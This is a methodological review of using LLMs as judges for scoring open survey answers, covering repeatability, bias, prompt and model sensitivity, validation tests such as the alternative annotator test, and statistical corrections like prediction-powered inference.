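Precision and recall measure how a judge did on one run, with one prompt and one model version. A researcher who later repeats the work with a reworded prompt may get different verdicts on the same answers. Even if the verdicts stay the same, they may all be wrong in the same way.

Inconsistency and systematic error are separate problems. A judge is repeatable if it always gives the same verdict for the same input. It is robust if the verdict stays the same when the prompt is reworded or the model is changed. It is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction, for example if its scores are usually too low. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction from measurement theory, in which random errors make a measure unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid.

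Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 7 for effort, and two judges each score it three times:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Judge A is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. Judge B never gives the same score twice, but its average is right. Extra runs help only Judge B, because the expected squared error of an average of k runs is:

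error = bias² + variance / k

Judge A has a bias of −2 and no variance, so averaging repeated runs leaves its squared error at 4. Judge B has no bias and a variance of 0.67, so averaging three runs cuts its squared error from 0.67 to 0.22.

Von der Heyde and colleagues found a real case like Judge A when they had three models classify the same German survey answers twice. Mistral NeMo gave every answer the same classification both times, but it was much less accurate than GPT-4o, which changed a few.

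### Running the same judge again

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reran GPT-5.4-mini as a judge at temperature 0 on 200 chatbot replies to prompts about social groups. The judge sorted each reply into one of five classes, such as a refusal or a direct answer, and 193 replies got the same class both times. For 188 replies, it also gave the same verdict on whether the reply contained a stereotype. Most of the changes were in long replies that scored close to the cut-off. If classes changed at the same rate in a survey of 10,000 answers, about 350 answers would change class on a rerun.

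In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores to 94% of texts across three runs at temperature 0. This is a slightly stricter test, because all three scores had to match.

Estimates of how consistently LLM judges repeat their own verdicts vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025), by Haldar and Hockenmaier, tested three models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, and its alpha across runs was 0.56. Norman and colleagues used the same benchmark at temperature 0 and found an average retest reliability of 0.94 across 16 judges. The two studies tested different models and may have used different settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

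Averaging an LLM judge's scores over several runs makes them more consistent. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each of 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times at its default settings. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all runs give identical scores, was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Averaging does not remove errors that all the runs share, so the average may still be wrong.

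Aggregate scores also vary less between runs than single verdicts do. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but that was still about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. In a survey, the share of answers judged bad might hardly change between runs, even though the judge rejects a partly different set of respondents each time.

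### Why temperature 0 is not enough

An LLM writes one token at a time. It calculates a score z for every possible next token, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the two leading tokens score 2.0 and 1.9 and no others are close, the first has a probability of 52% at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.1 and over 99.99% at 0.01. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software has to either pick the top token directly or use a very small number. Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest that using a very small number may explain why the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were not perfectly repeatable.

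A judge that always picks the highest-scoring token can still give different outputs for the same input, because the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the servers are. When "true" and "false" are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide the verdict. If the judge writes its reason first, an early change of one word can also change the verdict.

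Chatbot websites usually do not let users set the temperature. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026) prompted three chatbots to minimise it, but a prompt does not change that setting. Over ten repeats, the chatbots' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.68 for Claude to 0.84 for ChatGPT on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores.

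### When the model changes

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can update or withdraw it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured what an upgrade can do. Twelve LLMs scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how the average score changed between older and newer models from the same company:

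| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a survey company switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two waves of a survey, it might report a sharp fall in answer quality that never happened. Keeping the old model is not always possible, as Sunkavalli found when Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

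Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it. A researcher can detect such changes by having the judge rescore a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100 essays. A model that runs on the researcher's own computer avoids the problem, because it changes only when the researcher replaces it.

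### Rewording the prompt

Ivey and colleagues tested robustness by having an AI write two new versions of each prompt for GPT-5.4, their judge of interview responses. Its average alpha with the students' median ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.71 with one version and 0.67 with the other. These averages hide large differences between the qualities being judged:

| | Original prompt | First rewording | Second rewording |
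|---|---|---|---|
| Personal significance | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Relevance to the question asked | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Contribution to the findings | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Relevance to the research question | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Agreement on specificity hardly changed. Agreement fell the most on relevance to the question asked, which is the quality closest to what survey researchers check. On relevance, GPT-5.4 looked better than a student with the original prompt but would have looked worse than the student with the second rewording. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since the comparison used 100 excerpts and default settings.

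Each alpha also measures a prompt's agreement with people, not with the other prompts, so two prompts could have the same alpha and still disagree about many responses. Comparing their verdicts directly would show whether the verdicts depend on the wording.

Sunkavalli found that rewording the rubric can also change which judges are strict. The order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed much the same with a rewritten Portuguese rubric (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed more with a rewritten English one (tau of 0.56).

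### Switching to another model

Accuracy on the German survey answers varied widely between models. Von der Heyde and colleagues measured it with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 whether the prompt contained only category names, added descriptions or added examples. Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo scored well below that. Both gained 0.18 when the prompt included examples, but neither caught up. Mistral's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the prompt, even though its output was perfectly repeatable.

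All three models did well on obvious reasons for taking part, such as payment or fun, with F1 scores around 0.9. They did badly on "don't know" and "???" answers and on the catch-all category for answers that fitted nowhere else. Human coders found the catch-all category among the five most common, but the models put far fewer answers in it, so their totals gave a different picture of why people take part. Further training on labelled answers, which means the judge is no longer zero-shot, raised GPT-4o's macro F1 to 0.87, mostly by improving these categories.

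The two open models were small, and all three models date from 2024, so newer models may differ less. But a researcher cannot assume that a prompt developed on one model will work as well on another.

### Severity

A judge is severe if it scores lower than people do and lenient if it scores higher. The average difference between its scores and human scores for the same texts measures this.

Di Pumpo and colleagues found that LLM judges were generally more lenient than experts. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored chatbot-written health messages that experts had already rated on five qualities, with a maximum total of 25. The experts' median total was 16, compared with 18 for Claude and Gemini and 19 for ChatGPT. Scores of 1 or 2 out of 5 made up 26% of the experts' ratings but only 3% of Claude's. However, Claude and Gemini were stricter than the experts about the quality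 of the information.

The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, the rubric and the people who set the standard, so a researcher has to measure it in each new survey. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to be agreeable. This cannot fully explain the errors, because 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were harsher than the human graders, and von Felten's GPT-4o-mini flagged far too many game descriptions as low-effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lenient about the health messages but the harshest of the 12 on the Portuguese essays, with scores 189 points below the human ones.

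Correlation with human scores does not measure how severely a judge scores. Sunkavalli's judges correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. On a separate set of English essays, two trained people differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Part of the error is easy to correct. A researcher can have people score a sample of texts, calculate the judge's average error on them and subtract it from all the judge's scores. With 100 human-scored essays, this lowered the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error can still change who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays originally had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. The correction cut this to 10%, but another 16% then had a failing human score and a passing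 score from Nova Lite.

Subtracting one number also works only if a judge is equally harsh on good and bad texts. On some of the English essay sets, the judges were too generous to weak essays relative to strong ones, but on another they did the opposite. A judge that favored weak texts in this way would accept poor survey answers and mark down the best ones.

### Length

Norman and colleagues tested for length bias by correlating the difference in length between two chatbot replies with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including models from early 2026. They conclude that length bias has become small, at least for this kind of comparison in English.

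Even a good judge's choices may correlate with length, because longer replies may be better. A fairer test would be to compare texts of different lengths that people rated equally, or to add words that contribute nothing and check whether the score rises.

LLM judges may still underrate short answers when they score each answer on its own. In Ivey and colleagues' study, some of GPT-5.4's worst disagreements with the students came from underrating very short responses. These errors were hand-picked, so they do not show how common the problem is. But a judge with this tendency would penalise survey respondents who gave a complete answer in three words.

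### Language and dialect

Testing for language bias requires comparing a judge's errors on answers of equal quality in two languages. Di Pumpo and colleagues found no difference between ratings of English and Italian messages, but the evidence is weak. The odds of a higher rating for English messages were 1.05 times those for Italian ones, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 2.73, so a large difference in either direction is possible. The analysis also combined human and LLM ratings, so it could miss a case in which the LLMs favoured English and the experts favoured Italian.

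None of these studies tested dialect in survey answers, but there is reason to expect that it would bias the scores. Kumar and colleagues gave seven recent models prompts about people with different accents and language backgrounds. When the models answered, they chose the stereotypical option 71% of the time on average, where 50% would be neutral. Averages for individual models ranged from 53% for GPT-5.4-mini to 88% for one version of Grok 4.1. A model that associates an accent with low intelligence might also mark down an answer written in dialect, although scoring an answer is a different task. A direct test would be to rewrite answers in a dialect without changing their meaning and see whether the scores fall.

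### The order of labels and answers

Researchers can test a judge for position bias by swapping the two texts it compares and checking whether it picks the same one. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the reply shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so some recent models still have this bias. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest retest reliability, at 0.992, because it repeatedly favored the same position.

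A survey judge usually scores one answer at a time, but its prompt still lists the labels in some order. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then reordered the options or reversed the question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with fewer changes in the larger models. In rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unstable. This matters for survey judges because bad answers are usually rare too. Von der Heyde and colleagues shuffled the categories in every prompt, which turns a bias toward the first label into random error.

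Researchers may also put many answers into one prompt to save money. A mediocre answer could then score higher after ten bad answers than after ten good ones. Von der Heyde and colleagues avoided this by sending each answer separately. Researchers who use batches can shuffle the answers into new batches, run the judge again, and count how many verdicts change.

Asking for several scores at once can cause a similar problem, because one overall impression may affect them all. When Sunkavalli had six of the judges score the five essay criteria in separate requests, the median correlation between the scores, after accounting for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Effort, relevance and completeness are therefore probably best scored in separate requests too.

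### When a second judge adds little

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each misjudge 100 of 1,000 answers. If their mistakes are independent, they both misjudge only about ten answers, and their disagreements reveal the other 180 or so mistakes. If their mistakes are identical, they never disagree, so comparing them reveals none of the 100 errors.

The same applies to averaging scores. If k judges have errors of equal variance v, and any two judges' errors correlate at c, the variance of the average error is:

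v × (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k

With two judges, the variance falls by half if c is 0 but by only 2.5% if c is 0.95.

In *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, He and Schonlau (2021) tested two older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest, both trained on word counts. The classifiers sorted answers to three survey questions, including one about what a patient should do when the doctor has no appointment free in time. They were right 58% to 79% of the time, compared with 82% to 97% for human coders.

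He and Schonlau then divided the answers into about 30 groups by how likely the classifiers were to get them wrong, and compared error rates across the groups. The two classifiers' error rates correlated at 0.95 to 1.00, so adding the second would have helped very little. A classifier's error rates correlated with a human coder's at 0.31 to 0.89, about as closely as two human coders' did with each other (0.29 to 0.65). Grouping the answers by the classifiers' likelihood of error probably raised the correlation between the classifiers. They still clearly made more errors on the same kinds of answers, unsurprisingly, since they were trained on the same words and labels.

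Two different LLM judges seem to agree less than one judge does with itself. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed almost perfectly with itself, but its alpha with a second LLM was only 0.63. But different LLMs can still share errors that averaging does not remove. Averaging all 12 of Sunkavalli's judges would still give scores about 88 points below the human ones, because nearly all the judges were too harsh. A researcher can find out whether a second LLM is worth the cost only by measuring both judges' errors against human labels and comparing them.

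### What the judge's reasons can show

Many judges give a written reason with each verdict, but it may not fully explain how the judge decided. A reason written after the verdict cannot have caused it, and one written before can influence the verdict but may leave out other influences. For example, if a verdict changes when the labels are swapped, their order affected it, even if the reason discusses only the content of the answer.

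A judge's stated reason can also repeat the rubric while its score follows a different standard. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLMs often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused qualities such as fluency and relevance. The judge used by An and colleagues similarly departed from its rubric when it scored the hotel answer. People may also write a text specifically to influence its judge, and the judge's reason may not show that they succeeded.

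Researchers can use the reasons an LLM judge gives for its scores to find mistakes. If a reason mentions a complaint the respondent never made, or contradicts the score, a person should check that answer. A sensible reason is much weaker evidence that the score is right, because an LLM can also write a plausible justification for a wrong score. To find out what affects a judge's scores, it is better to change one feature of the answer or prompt at a time and see whether the score changes than to rely on the judge's reasons.

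## The case for replacing human annotators, premise by premise

A researcher can know how repeatable and how biased an LLM judge is and still not know whether it may take over from human annotators. The case for replacement rests on four premises:

1. LLMs agree with humans about as well as humans agree with one another.
2. Human labels have no better claim to be right than LLM labels do.
3. Agreement on a checked sample carries over to the answers that nobody checked.
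4. The remaining errors do not change the conclusions that researchers draw.

If all four premises hold, LLMs may replace human annotators. Most published evidence is about how well LLM judges agree with people, but a judge can agree well with people and still lead a study to a false conclusion.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the question of agreement into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 answers. The researcher then takes these steps:

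1. Set one annotator aside, say Anna.
2. For each answer, calculate what share of the other annotators gave the same label as the LLM, and what share gave the same label as Anna.
3. Count how often the LLM's share is at least as high as Anna's, and how often Anna's is at least as high as the LLM's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's rate falls short of Anna's by less than a margin, ε.
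5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects how much cheaper the LLM is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that the LLM matches the others better than Anna on 15 of 100 answers, Anna does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The LLM's rate is 80% and Anna's is 85%. The test statistic is:

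t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the gap of 0.05, n is 100, and s is the standard deviation of the answer-by-answer results, about 0.59. With a margin of 0.2, t is −2.5 and the p-value is below 0.01, so the LLM wins even though it did slightly worse than Anna. With a margin of 0.1, t is −0.8 and it does not win. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets and found that nearly all passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. Passing therefore means that the LLM is not much worse than a person, and the researcher should decide how much worse is acceptable before seeing the results.

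When one label is common, ties can let a useless judge pass. Suppose three experts agree perfectly that 12 of 100 survey answers are bad. A judge that never flags anything ties with each expert on 88 answers and loses on 12. With the expert margin of 0.2, t is −2.4, so the judge beats all three experts and passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a correction that gives rare labels more weight. If the 12 bad answers together count as much as the 88 good ones, the judge's rate of ties and wins drops from 88% to 50%, compared with 100% for each expert, and it fails. Survey researchers should use the weighted version, because bad answers are usually rare.

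Studies with a single expert, such as the one by An and colleagues, can use another version of the test, which checks whether the LLM matches the expert better than non-experts do. Passing it would justify choosing the LLM over crowd workers, but would not show that the LLM is as good as another expert.

### Equivalence testing

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between an LLM and a person, the LLM may be as good as the person, or the sample may be too small to tell. An equivalence test requires evidence that the two are alike. The researcher sets a margin in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the lower limit and one to rule out a difference above the upper limit. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A non-inferiority test, such as the alternative annotator test, checks only that the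 LLM is not too much worse.

These invented results show the change in Krippendorff's alpha when an LLM replaces one annotator, with a margin of 0.10:

| Change in alpha | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 | No difference found | Not shown | Not shown |
| −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 | Difference found | Yes | Yes |
| +0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Difference found | No | Yes |

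He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one annotator at a time with an LLM and tested whether agreement among annotators (alpha) stayed equivalent. The test established equivalence for film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not for data from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result does not prove that the LLM differed from people.

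Equivalence is the right standard for a study of how people disagree, because an LLM that made the labels more uniform would hide that disagreement. Researchers who only want to remove bad answers have no reason to reject a judge for being too consistent, so non-inferiority suits them better.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a non-inferiority test for crowd labels, where different workers label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the LLM's label and compares alpha before and after the swap. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by a tenth, so a human alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. They warn against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

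They ran the test on 18 LLMs and 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when each model used its most successful prompting method, but that figure is probably optimistic, since several attempts on the same data give a model more chances to pass by luck. Many failures came from small open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. The task mattered most, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasion. The premise about agreement therefore holds only for some tasks, and researchers have to test it for each one.

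### Whose label is right

When an LLM and a person disagree about whether an answer is relevant, either may be wrong, or the answer and the rubric may allow both readings. Nakamura and colleagues think ambiguity is often the cause, because LLMs and people tend to disagree on the same texts and a clearer codebook made both agree more. They conclude that annotation quality alone gives researchers little reason to prefer attentive human coders.

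The overlap in difficult texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a difficult text can still have one right answer. Students disagree most about the hardest problems in a mathematics exam, even when each problem has only one solution. The codebook experiment is more convincing because it changed the rules and kept the texts the same.

The argument also leaves out what the data are for, and agreement alone cannot show that a rubric suits that purpose. Suppose a hotel guest writes "shower cold, otherwise fine". A maintenance team looking for faults needs this answer, but a marketing team looking for reasons to choose the hotel does not. If the rubric never mentions the purpose, an LLM and a person can agree perfectly and both discard the answer the maintenance team wanted. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in keyword counts, which coders can produce with near-perfect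 consistency but which may not measure the concept the researcher cares about.

This objection does not favor every human label over the LLM's. A crowd worker who has only the rubric knows no more about its purpose than the LLM does. The researcher who designed the study knows more, and so may an expert who will use the answers. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind between human annotators of evaluative language in TED talks. The LLMs agreed most with a trained linguist, while linguistics students did not reach high agreement. The premise that human labels have no better claim to be right is therefore plausible for hired annotators who work only from written instructions, but doubtful for people who know things the instructions leave out.

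Respondents may know what they meant better than human coders or LLMs do. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), Hong, Potteiger and Zapata used their company's software to have GPT-4.1 predict how about 10,000 baseball fans had rated a day at the ballpark from the fans' written explanations. The predictions were within one point of the actual rating 67% of the time, but about one point too low on average. Some fans who gave high ratings wrote mostly about queues and parking. The paper also cites a study in which respondents categorised their own answers. The respondents' categories agreed only moderately with those of trained coders (kappa of 0.46), so coders and LLMs could agree with one another and still misread what people meant.

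### The measurement critique

Chehbouni and colleagues describe the problem in terms of measurement theory. Early studies of LLM judges relied on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. The correlation is good evidence only if the established measure is valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of computer-written text often are not. Studies define their criteria differently or not at all, and annotators may understand a criterion differently from the researchers.

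Their main example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies asked LLMs to rate one summary at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency or left it out. A correlation between such scores does not show that the LLM and the annotators judged the same quality.

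Other kinds of validity require evidence from outside the labels. An effort score has discriminant validity if it measures something other than length, and predictive validity if people with low scores tend to fail attention checks. Researchers can test both without deciding whether a human or an LLM label is right.

The critique also reveals a tension in the argument for replacement. An LLM's agreement with human labels supports using it only if those labels are fairly good, so the more reason there is to doubt them, the less that agreement means.

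### What carries over from a checked sample

Researchers can estimate a judge's accuracy on a full set of answers by checking a random sample. If they check 100 of 10,000 survey answers and find that the judge rated 90 correctly, its accuracy on the whole survey is probably between 83% and 94%. This estimate applies only to that survey, prompt and model.

An LLM that succeeds at one annotation task may fail at a closely related one. When Calderon and colleagues tested LLMs on images of skin lesions, the models passed the tests for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Hong and colleagues cite a replication of 27 annotation tasks in which median accuracy was 0.85, but precision or recall fell below 0.5 on nine tasks.

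There is less evidence about new languages, because An and colleagues' relevance ratings in English and Korean came from different kinds of annotators.

A new group of respondents can give kinds of answers that were rare in the sample used to check the judge. For example, a sample of only opt-in respondents might include too few "don't know" answers for anyone to notice that the judge handles them badly.

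Whether an LLM passes also depends on which annotators it is compared with. In Omar and colleagues' tests on the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

A new model version also needs a new check, since Sunkavalli found that an upgrade could shift average essay scores by more than 100 points. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately but consider this impractical for hundreds of domains. A company that runs many surveys could instead have people label 50 random answers from each, and repeat the full validation if the judge gets ten or more wrong. This would catch a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% about 96% of the time, and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if accuracy stayed at 90%.

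### How errors distort a comparison

Even a small number of errors can change a conclusion if they are more common in one group. Suppose a survey has 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 people who write in a second language, and 10% of the answers are bad in each group. A judge catches 86% of bad answers in both groups, but it wrongly flags 3% of the native speakers' good answers and 10% of the second-language writers' good answers:

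| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are bad | 10% | 10% |
| Answers that the judge flags | 11.3% | 17.6% |

The judge scores 93% of all answers correctly, but its errors produce a highly significant difference between two groups that do not differ. A larger survey would make the false result look even more certain.

A judge with the same error rates in both groups shrinks any real difference between them but does not create one. With a recall of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03, a real gap of ten percentage points appears as 8.3.

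### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often LLM labels change the result of a study. It defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, even if the researcher did not intend it.

They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 LLMs label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with LLM labels, and counted the LLM's result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion:

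| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that human labels do not show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, but its labels showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

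More accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. On one task, some LLM labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed more, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions. A judge can therefore satisfy the premise about agreement even if its errors are not harmless.

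A dishonest researcher could do much worse by picking a convenient model and prompt, producing a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed and reversing 68% of the real differences. There were at least 90 combinations to choose from for each hypothesis, which makes these figures less surprising. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

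The study is strong evidence that small labelling errors can matter, but the 31% does not measure how much worse LLMs are than people. The study compares LLMs with random baselines, but not with a second team of human annotators, whose labels would also have changed some conclusions. Those changes would be most likely near the threshold of statistical significance, where the LLMs also made the most errors. The 31% is also not a forecast for a particular survey. About half the hypotheses grouped texts by a keyword, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". An LLM can see the keyword, which can influence its labels, while a survey judge usually isn't told a respondent's age or gender. Current models may also do better than GPT-4o.

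### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct the share of answers it flags. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, is:

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

Here b is the true share of bad answers, p is the share the judge flags, r is its recall and f is its false-alarm rate. The formula follows because the flagged answers are either bad ones the judge caught or good ones it flagged by mistake, so p = r × b + f × (1 − b). If a judge flags 12% of answers, with a recall of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03, the true share is 0.09 / 0.83, or about 10.8%.

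The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 14.0% if the rate were 0 instead of 0.03, and 7.7% if the rate were 0.058. The gibberish test by An and colleagues used 50 clean texts, which were too few to tell these rates apart.

Comparing groups requires separate error rates for each one. The formula recovers the true 10% for both native speakers and second-language writers when it uses each group's own rates. If it uses their pooled false-alarm rate of 6.5% instead, it gives 6.0% for native speakers and 14.0% for second-language writers, a larger false gap than before the correction.

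The formula removes the need to assume that errors are harmless, but it works only if the error rates in the checked sample also hold for the other answers. Estimating a recall of 0.86 to within about seven percentage points takes roughly 100 bad answers. If 10.8% of answers are bad, people would have to label about 900 random answers to find that many. They would have to repeat this whenever the model, prompt or type of respondent changed.

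### Adding a random human sample

Two newer methods avoid borrowing error rates from another survey. People label a random sample of the survey under study, and the researcher uses the differences between their labels and the LLM's to correct the total. Prediction-powered inference calculates:

estimate = average LLM label for all answers + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample

Suppose an LLM flags 12% of 10,000 answers as bad, and people label a random 500. In this sample, the LLM wrongly flags 14 answers and misses 8 bad ones. The correction is (8 − 14) / 500, or −1.2 percentage points, so the estimated share of bad answers is 10.8%. Its 95% interval is roughly 8.9% to 12.7%. People would have to label about 1,000 answers to get an equally narrow interval without the LLM.

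Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each answer, so that researchers can use the corrected labels in a regression. In its simplest form, an answer in the human sample gets this label:

corrected label = LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π

Here π is the probability of choosing that answer for the sample, 0.05 in the example. All other answers keep their LLM labels. A false alarm gets a corrected label of 1 − 20, or −19, and a missed bad answer gets 20. These labels average out correctly even though they fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. With 1,200 flags, and 14 false alarms and 8 missed bad answers in the sample, the total is 1,200 − 14 × 20 + 8 × 20 = 1,080, or 10.8% of the answers. The probability may differ between answers, so researchers can have people label more answers from a small group, as long as they know each probability and none is zero.

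With these methods, researchers no longer have to assume that agreement measured elsewhere carries over to their own data, or that errors are harmless. Poor agreement makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, both methods treat the human labels as correct, so they help only a researcher who rejects the premise that human labels are no more likely to be right than the model's. Both methods also need a few hundred human labels in each new survey, with enough in every group the researcher wants to compare.

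Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference. Both greatly reduced false differences, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mix of human and LLM labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used an LLM. In the worked example, the LLM saves people so much labelling because it disagrees with them on only 22 of 500 answers. When an LLM disagrees with people more often, its labels add less information, and a sample labelled only by people can be the better choice.

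### Bounds without a single true label

Both sampling methods assume that each answer has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds on the share of bad answers for cases where some answers are ambiguous. Counting every ambiguous answer as good gives the lower bound, and counting every one as bad gives the upper bound. If 9% of answers are clearly bad and another 4% are ambiguous, the share of bad answers is between 9% and 13%.

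To avoid having people read every answer, the researcher runs several LLMs and provisionally treats an answer as ambiguous if their labels differ. People then judge a random sample to correct the estimated share of ambiguous answers. If the LLMs' labels differ on 6% of all answers, and on 30 of the 500 in the sample, but people find only 20 of the 500 ambiguous, the corrected share is 6% + (20 − 30) / 500, or 4%. Calling a clear answer ambiguous only widens the bounds, while missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to treat an answer as ambiguous whenever they can defend another label.

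The bounds remove the need to decide whether people or LLMs are right about ambiguous answers. In their basic form, they still assume that all other answers are labeled correctly. That is doubtful for LLM labels, since several LLMs can agree on a wrong one, though an extension in the paper relaxes this assumption. People also have to review a random sample for ambiguity, after any needed improvements to the codebook.

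Bounds can easily be too wide to settle a comparison. If the share of bad answers is between 9% and 13% in one group and between 11% and 15% in another, the second group's share could be anywhere from two percentage points lower to six higher.

All these methods correct totals and comparisons, but they cannot show whether a particular answer should be rejected. A corrected label of −19 is useful in an average but meaningless for judging the person who wrote the answer. Researchers who want to report how many answers are bad can let an LLM label nearly all of them and then correct the total. If they want to remove respondents from the data, they still need the LLM, or a person who reviews its flags, to be right about each one.
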